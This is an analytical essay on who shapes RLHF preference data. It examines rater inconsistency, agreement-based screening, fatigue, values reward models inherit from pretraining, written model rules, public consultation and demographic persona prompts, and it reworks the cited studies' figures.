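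If raters have no preferences, their ratings can't be evidence of them. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that raters lacked preferences in PRISM and *PluriHarms*. For *PluriHarms*, the same 100 people each rated 150 prompts for harm from 0 to 100, using their own values.

The first measure compares one person's scores for two nearly identical items and counts a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. A PRISM participant scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A *PluriHarms* participant gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request in different words.

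By this measure, 240 of 673 pairs of scores in *PluriHarms* (36%) were inconsistent. But only three of the seven pairs of prompts asked for the same thing. In another pair, one prompt asked how a school records grades and the other asked what personal details it keeps, which many people would reasonably find more intrusive. By the paper's own later classification, more than 100 of the 240 differences were in the direction that Ghafouri and colleagues considered correct. Even on the three equivalent pairs, 29% of people's scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. For PRISM, the paper gives a rate of 20% in the main text and 55% in an appendix, from a much larger set of pairs at the same similarity threshold.

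This inconsistency can cancel out across a pool of raters. Two equivalent prompts about finding weaknesses in software had average scores of 48 and 49, although 22% of people scored them more than 30 points apart. But the two reactor prompts averaged 80 and 65, so a change of wording moved the average by 15 points with practically the same raters.

The second measure looks at how much a person's ratings vary within one theme, such as self-harm or privacy:

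inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected in random sets of the person's ratings

A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Most people's average ratio was below 1. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is associated with leniency, so it isn't neutral noise.

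Part of this link may come from how consistency is measured. Suppose one person gives five prompts about self-harm scores of 90, 95, 95, 100 and 100, and another gives them 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90. The variances are 14 and 450. If random sets of either person's ratings have a variance of 900, their ratios are 0.02 and 0.5. The second person looks far less consistent, but may be distinguishing mild prompts from serious ones, and might give the same scores next week. The prompts in *PluriHarms* vary in severity by design, so a person who rates everything in a serious theme as very harmful will tend to score as both strict and consistent.

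The paper's abstract and main text report that filtering out highly inconsistent raters flips the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts, but the appendix suggests the figure is closer to 11%. It describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote, with 50 as the threshold for harm. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the label for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it for 11. The 18.6% may come from adding the two counts, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%, though the paper doesn't explain it. The effect of filtering would probably be smaller on ordinary data, because *PluriHarms* contains many borderline prompts by design.

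Age, gender, ethnicity, education and politics explained almost none of the differences in the inconsistency ratio. A company could therefore drop its less consistent raters and get stricter labels without much changing the pool's demographics. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether those labels would train a better model.

### Screening by agreement

Developers can also screen raters by how often they agree with the developers' researchers or with the majority of raters. According to Coyne, the InstructGPT team used 75% agreement with its researchers as a soft cut-off for applicants. Either kind of screening can undo efforts to recruit a diverse pool.

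Suppose 70% of applicants belong to group A and 30% to group B, and the company gives each applicant 20 contested items to rate. To pass, an applicant has to match the majority's label on at least 15. If members of A match it 80% of the time and members of B 70% of the time, then 80% of the applicants from A pass but only 42% of those from B. A ten-point difference in how often the groups match the majority therefore reduces group B's share from 30% of applicants to 18% of those who pass.

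The screen is also most likely to remove the members of group B who consistently disagree with group A. This narrows the gap between the groups as well as shrinking B's share, and both changes reduce B's effect on the average rating. If the company then reweights the remaining members of B to 30%, it restores the group's share of the influence but not the views of the people it turned away.

This is a calculation, and none of the works cited here measured a pool's demographics before and after such a screen. The effect should be small if the test items have obvious answers or a rulebook settles them. It should be largest when a company asks for raters' own opinions and then removes people for holding unusual ones. Röttger and colleagues point out that with descriptive instructions, agreement between raters can measure how subjective a task is, but not how well the raters are doing it.

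Some checks depend much less on a rater's values. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues included attention tests with only one sensible answer. For example, if the prompt asked for a science project essay, the other answers might be a recipe, a joke and advice on booking a cruise. Auditors also read samples of raters' written explanations, and the researchers removed more than 350 people who failed several checks. The explanations had to be in English, though, so that audit may have favoured fluent English speakers.

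Another option is to show raters some items twice and check whether their answers match. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 job. A rater with unusual but stable views would pass, because the check compares raters only with themselves. It can't detect when raters consistently interpret a word like "helpful" differently from one another, such as one reading it as "informative" and another as "comforting".

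### Pay, speed and fatigue

Pay for this work varies widely. The median in the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity was $15 an hour, while the vendor for Community Alignment paid $28 to $90, depending on country and education. Better pay might attract different people, make the same people more careful, or both. Comparing the two projects can't separate these effects, because the tasks and workers also differed. Zhang and colleagues describe raters putting speed before care as a common problem in crowdsourced work, but did not test how pay or speed targets affect it.

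*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes how raters' strain or fatigue could affect what a model learns. It presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no data. In their account, the probability that a rater prefers an answer depends partly on the rater's state, and the reward model learns the average over all the states in the data. Errors caused by strain therefore average out if they are random, but not if strain pushes most raters the same way.

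Suppose raters pick the shorter of two equally good answers half the time when they are rested and 60% of the time when they are tired. If they do half their work tired, the shorter answer wins 55% of comparisons, however many people take part. With β at 0.1, as in the earlier worked example, training would raise that 55% to about 88%. Recruiting from other demographic groups wouldn't help if the new raters worked the same hours. Agreement checks wouldn't catch this bias either, because tired raters would agree with one another.

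Shared conditions also reduce how much information a large pool provides. If the errors of *n* raters have an average correlation of ρ with one another, the pool's average is only as precise as that of a smaller number of independent raters:

effective number of raters = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With 100 raters and a correlation of just .05, the effective number is about 17.

Nobody knows how large such effects are. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, most public evidence of strain among these workers comes from content moderation and safety labelling, where people may spend whole shifts on disturbing material. Much less evidence covers workers who choose between ordinary chatbot answers. Strain could carry over if vendors move people between the two kinds of work.

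None of these studies varied pay or workload together with the makeup of the pool. In commercial data the two probably vary together, because vendors hire in countries with very different wages. If raters in one country also work longer shifts or face tighter speed targets, some of the apparent national difference in values may come from working conditions. A company could test this by giving raters in both countries the same hours and targets for a few weeks and checking whether the difference shrinks.

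## Which values are set by pretraining, written rules and AI judges

Raters adjust a model that already leans toward certain values, because pretraining and fine-tuning come first. Companies also write rules for their models and use other models to apply them, so raters no longer make some of the decisions. Changing the rater pool therefore has less effect the more these influences determine a model's values.

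### Leanings inherited from the base model

Developers build a reward model by taking an existing language model, making it output a score instead of the next word, and training it on preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the original model's leanings survive this training.

The researchers tested ten leading public reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and the others on Google's Gemma. Each model scored every entry in its vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" To compare the models, the researchers used a list from psychology that sorts words into *agency* (such as success and freedom) and *communion* (such as love and family).

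Across 27 ways of asking about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The difference was moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. Both groups favoured communion words, but the Llama-based models did so less strongly. On average, a Gemma-based model's ten highest-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words, while a Llama-based model's included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

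The researchers found the same split in the word probabilities of the pretrained Llama and Gemma models, before any preference training. They then trained reward models from Llama and Gemma using identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed open. Switching datasets made little difference, but the gap largely closed when the researchers increased the data to around 100,000 comparisons. That amount was not enough to close the gap for reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen, which leaned even further towards communion than Gemma's. A Llama and a Gemma reward model from another team still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because that team's method is designed to preserve more of the original model.

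Changing the preference data therefore reduced the inherited leaning but didn't reliably remove it. Raters may still have more influence than this suggests, since neither dataset was about freedom and love, and Christian and colleagues did not vary who did the rating. Comparisons that target the leaning might remove it much faster, just as one-sided labels on immigration moved models that ordinary preference data had barely changed. One-word answers are also a limited measure of values, since a model that scores "freedom" highly may still give ordinary advice about family.

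A leaning inherited from pretraining can affect the final model twice, because the language model and the reward model often start from the same base model. Suppose a fine-tuned model answers "freedom" twice as often as "love", and raters are evenly split between the two. The reward model should score both answers equally. But if it inherits a 0.1-point lead for "freedom", reinforcement learning with β at 0.1 multiplies the odds of that answer by about 2.7 and raises its share from 67% to 84%.

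Fine-tuning can pass on another model's leanings as well. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on WildChat made models more neutral because its answers came from GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model that tended to give neutral, refusal-style replies. If OpenAI's raters helped make GPT-3.5 neutral, their judgements also influenced the models that other people later trained on its answers.

### How much of the ratings a reward model absorbs

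A reward model may also fail to learn some of the raters' preferences. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) examined 160,800 comparisons that Anthropic had released for training models to be helpful and harmless. They used two versions of a small reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant, one trained on these comparisons and one not.

The reward model gave the higher score to the raters' preferred answer in 57% of pairs before it was trained on their preferences, and in 74% afterwards. Its scores therefore still didn't match its training data in 26% of pairs. In 8% of pairs, its scores had matched the raters' preferences before this training but no longer did afterwards.

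Revel and colleagues call this "alignment resistance", but some of it would occur even in a perfect reward model. If 74% of people prefer the first answer in every pair and each pair gets one rating, a model that always predicts the majority's choice will agree with 74% of the ratings. The other 26% could be minority opinions, careless clicks or real failures to learn. The answers in many pairs were also hard to tell apart. GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers used to label the answers, found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness for 73% of the pairs.

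When GPT-4 Turbo found a difference, it usually agreed with the reward model. It agreed with the human choice in 86% of the pairs on which both versions of the reward model agreed with raters, but in only 34% of those on which both disagreed. The raters may have made mistakes in those pairs, or the two AI models may apply a standard of harmlessness that some people don't share. If the models do apply such a standard, raters whose views are rare in pretraining text would have the most trouble getting those views into a reward model. The dataset doesn't identify the raters' demographics, so nobody can check whether this happened.

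Training taught the reward model to favor harmless answers, which was its makers' main goal. Before training, a harmless answer scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one, other things equal. After training, it scored 2.09 points higher. The reward model has only 435 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and a larger one might fit its data better.

### Whose opinions reward models favour

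Another approach is to compare a finished reward model's scores with what different groups think. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) had seven public reward models score each possible answer to 493 questions from American opinion polls, converted the scores into percentages, and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

How closely the scores matched people's opinions depended mostly on the reward model. In a similar test with PRISM data, the match with participants as a whole ranged from .732 to .930, where 1 is perfect. But the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, was much the same across the seven models, with an average correlation of .67. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, and matched some religious groups and people with strong political views less well.

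This result is surprising if one expects AI models to share the views of liberal graduates, but the method may partly explain it. Suppose a reward model scores two answers equally, which converts to 50% each. Its similarity score would be .95 with a group that splits 55 to 45, but only .60 with a group that splits 90 to 10. The model would seem to favour the first group just because that group is divided. People with strong political views tend to be less divided, so some of the ranking could reflect how united each group is.

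*Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using choices between real chatbot answers. It measures how often each of nine reward models gave the higher score to the answer that a PRISM participant had rated higher. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the best-matched and worst-matched groups for each trait.

| Trait | Smallest gap among the nine models | Largest gap |
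|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 | 16.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 8.4 |
| Location | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Age | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| Gender | 0.8 | 5.6 |

A trait with many groups tends to show a larger gap by chance, which may partly explain why religion looks by far the most important. If every group's figure had the same amount of random noise, the widest gap among ten groups would average about 1.8 times the widest gap among three. One model's 10.1-point gap by religion was not statistically significant. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so a reward model might match one group better because that group asked easier questions.

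Li and colleagues suggest that the gaps arise because companies hire raters unevenly around the world, but they had no data on who rated what. The base model or the choice of prompts could also produce the same gaps.

They also tried to reduce these gaps in two reward models. They had AI models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions in the role of different groups, then trained the reward models to score those answers equally. The average gap across traits fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points in one model and from 5.5 to 3.1 in the other, but the second model's score on a test of difficult chat questions also fell, from 84.9 to 73.9. Equal scores are a strange target, since a reward model that scored every answer the same would meet it and be useless. The training answers also reflected language models' impressions of the groups rather than responses from their members.

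### Written rules and the people who write them

AI models, rather than human raters, label some comparisons, and changing the demographics of the rater pool can't affect those labels. In *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's 2022 version of this method, a model writes two answers to a prompt. A judge model then compares them using a written principle, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful answer. The probabilities it gives to the two choices become the labels, and a reward model trains on them as it would on human labels. UltraFeedback, one of the two preference datasets that Bhatia and colleagues tested, also consists of AI judgements.

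Who writes the principles can still matter, because a principle affects every label, just as a sentence in raters' instructions does. An employee who persuades colleagues to change "prefer the more balanced answer" to "prefer the answer that best protects vulnerable people" could shift all the labels.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how the company writes the rules in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Anyone at the company can comment or propose changes, dozens of employees have written text for it, and people from several departments approve the final version. This process brings in different kinds of expertise, but it is not evidence of demographic diversity.

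A small group of drafters can easily lack people of a given background. If a group makes up 10% of a company's staff, a random team of 12 will include nobody from it 28% of the time, and a random team of 36 will include nobody from it 2% of the time. OpenAI's dozens of contributors therefore probably include someone from such a group, if they resemble a random selection of its staff. But as the research on work teams showed, someone can be on the team without their view making it into the text.

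The rules settle questions of value. In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first asking the user to justify the business ethically. A doctor who treats lung cancer and a shopkeeper who sells cigarettes might disagree about that, but the drafters' choice applies to everyone who asks. Users can override many of the Spec's defaults, such as its rules on tone, but not its hard limits on dangerous help. The drafters' choices therefore matter most where users can't override them or don't bother to.

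OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow its Model Spec, partly because training lags behind the text and partly because models sometimes generalise from training in unintended ways. A rule the drafters agree on may therefore change a model's behaviour less than they hoped.

Raters can also influence how a model applies a rule. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) gives the example of a rule that a model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, which people can interpret in many ways. The model that OpenAI used to apply its Model Spec had already been trained on human preference data, and the company thinks this probably affected how the model interpreted the rules. Replacing raters with rules and an AI judge may therefore leave earlier raters with some influence, which is much harder to trace.

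### Asking the public to help with the rules

A company can consult people outside its staff about its rules. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on them. Roughly half of the resulting document overlapped with Anthropic's own principles. Anthropic then trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes, while the two gave similar answers to political opinion questions.

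This exercise is valuable because it followed public input through to a trained model. But it can't show that demographic diversity made the difference, because the public differs from Anthropic's staff in occupation and knowledge of AI as well as in age and ethnicity, and the organisers didn't compare documents from differently composed groups.

In 2025, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 English readers living in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Without reading the Model Spec, each person ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the choices. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

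The 80% is an average, so it could hide large differences among participants. For example, the average would be 80% if 80% of participants agreed with the Spec 85% of the time and the other 20% agreed 60% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that disagreement among participants matters, but it concentrated on the preferences they shared. That is a reasonable way to write one set of defaults for everyone, but it made a minority's distinctive view unlikely to change the text, however many countries the participants came from.

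A reasoning model then used the feedback to look for disagreements and propose changes to the Spec. In a separate procedure, a researcher did the same. The researcher inferred from participants' reactions to one conversation that they wanted the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated procedure missed. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. The changes included updated guidelines on generating political content, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025).

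OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant, and its account reports no before-and-after test of a model. In another post about the Spec, OpenAI said its models followed the document significantly better than its best system from the previous May, though some of the improvement might have come from changes to the rules. That is evidence that the Spec as a whole affected training, but not that the public's contributions did. As of March 2026, the company still listed collective alignment among the feedback methods it was investing in.

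### Telling a model to answer as a member of a group

Telling an AI judge to answer as, say, a Black woman or a retired man would be much cheaper than recruiting people of many backgrounds. Elle tried this with reward models by adding a description of a person to each prompt in three different ways. The effects were small, and most models matched a group's opinions better without the description. On a test of stereotypes, the descriptions made two of five models more likely to reward stereotyped text and one less likely.

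Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (*LLM-as-a-Demographic*, 2026) ran a larger test with 23 open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. The models rated how offensive, polite or intimate texts were on a five-point scale, first without a profile and then in the role of someone defined by one or two of gender, age, race and education. The researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to the five ratings with real ratings from that group. The data came from 971 people and included the POPQUORN comments.

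When given no profile, the models produced ratings closest to those of White and college-educated people. Instruction-tuned models, the kind used in chatbots, matched White raters better than Black raters by .047 on a scale from 0 to 1. That gap is like moving 19% of the probability one step along the five-point scale.

Giving these models a profile often worsened their match with the group it described, although it should have improved it. Telling them to answer as a Black person reduced their match with Black raters by .033 on average and by .074 on offensiveness. For Black women, the match on offensiveness fell by .087. Profiles for White people and for men slightly improved the match. The next table shows why by comparing how far each group's average rating differed from the average for all raters with how far the profile moved the instruction-tuned models' ratings, again on a scale from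 0 to 1.

| Profile | Offensiveness: real difference | Offensiveness: model's shift | Politeness: real difference | Politeness: model's shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −.018 | −.026 | −.001 | +.051 |
| Black | +.052 | +.080 | +.028 | +.003 |
| Asian | −.003 | +.010 | −.027 | +.029 |
| Man | +.006 | −.004 | +.005 | +.020 |
| Woman | +.003 | +.039 | +.001 | +.009 |

Women rated offensiveness almost exactly as the whole pool did, but a female profile made the models rate texts as more offensive, as a stereotype might suggest. On politeness, only 5 of 11 profiles moved the models' ratings in the direction in which the group actually differed. Profiles still brought the politeness ratings closer to people's, because the models had rated the emails as much less polite than people did (.38 against .58), and nearly any increase helped.

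Getting 5 out of 11 right is about what chance would produce, but the test is a little unfair because several of the real differences are so close to zero that their direction means nothing. Even the largest difference, Black raters' higher offensiveness scores, lost its statistical significance when Maurer and colleagues reanalyzed POPQUORN. So the claim by Occhipinti and colleagues that the profile exaggerates this gap by about half is shaky. The stronger finding is that the profiles shifted ratings by .04 or .05 for groups that barely differed from the average.

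Bigger models matched people's ratings better overall, but profiles helped them no more than they helped small models. Profiles did help 10 of the 11 models without instruction tuning, though those models matched people's ratings less well to begin with. The researchers tested no proprietary models, and a stronger judge might do better.

A company that wants to use such profiles would have to recruit real members of each group and check the profiles against their ratings of the kind of text it plans to judge.
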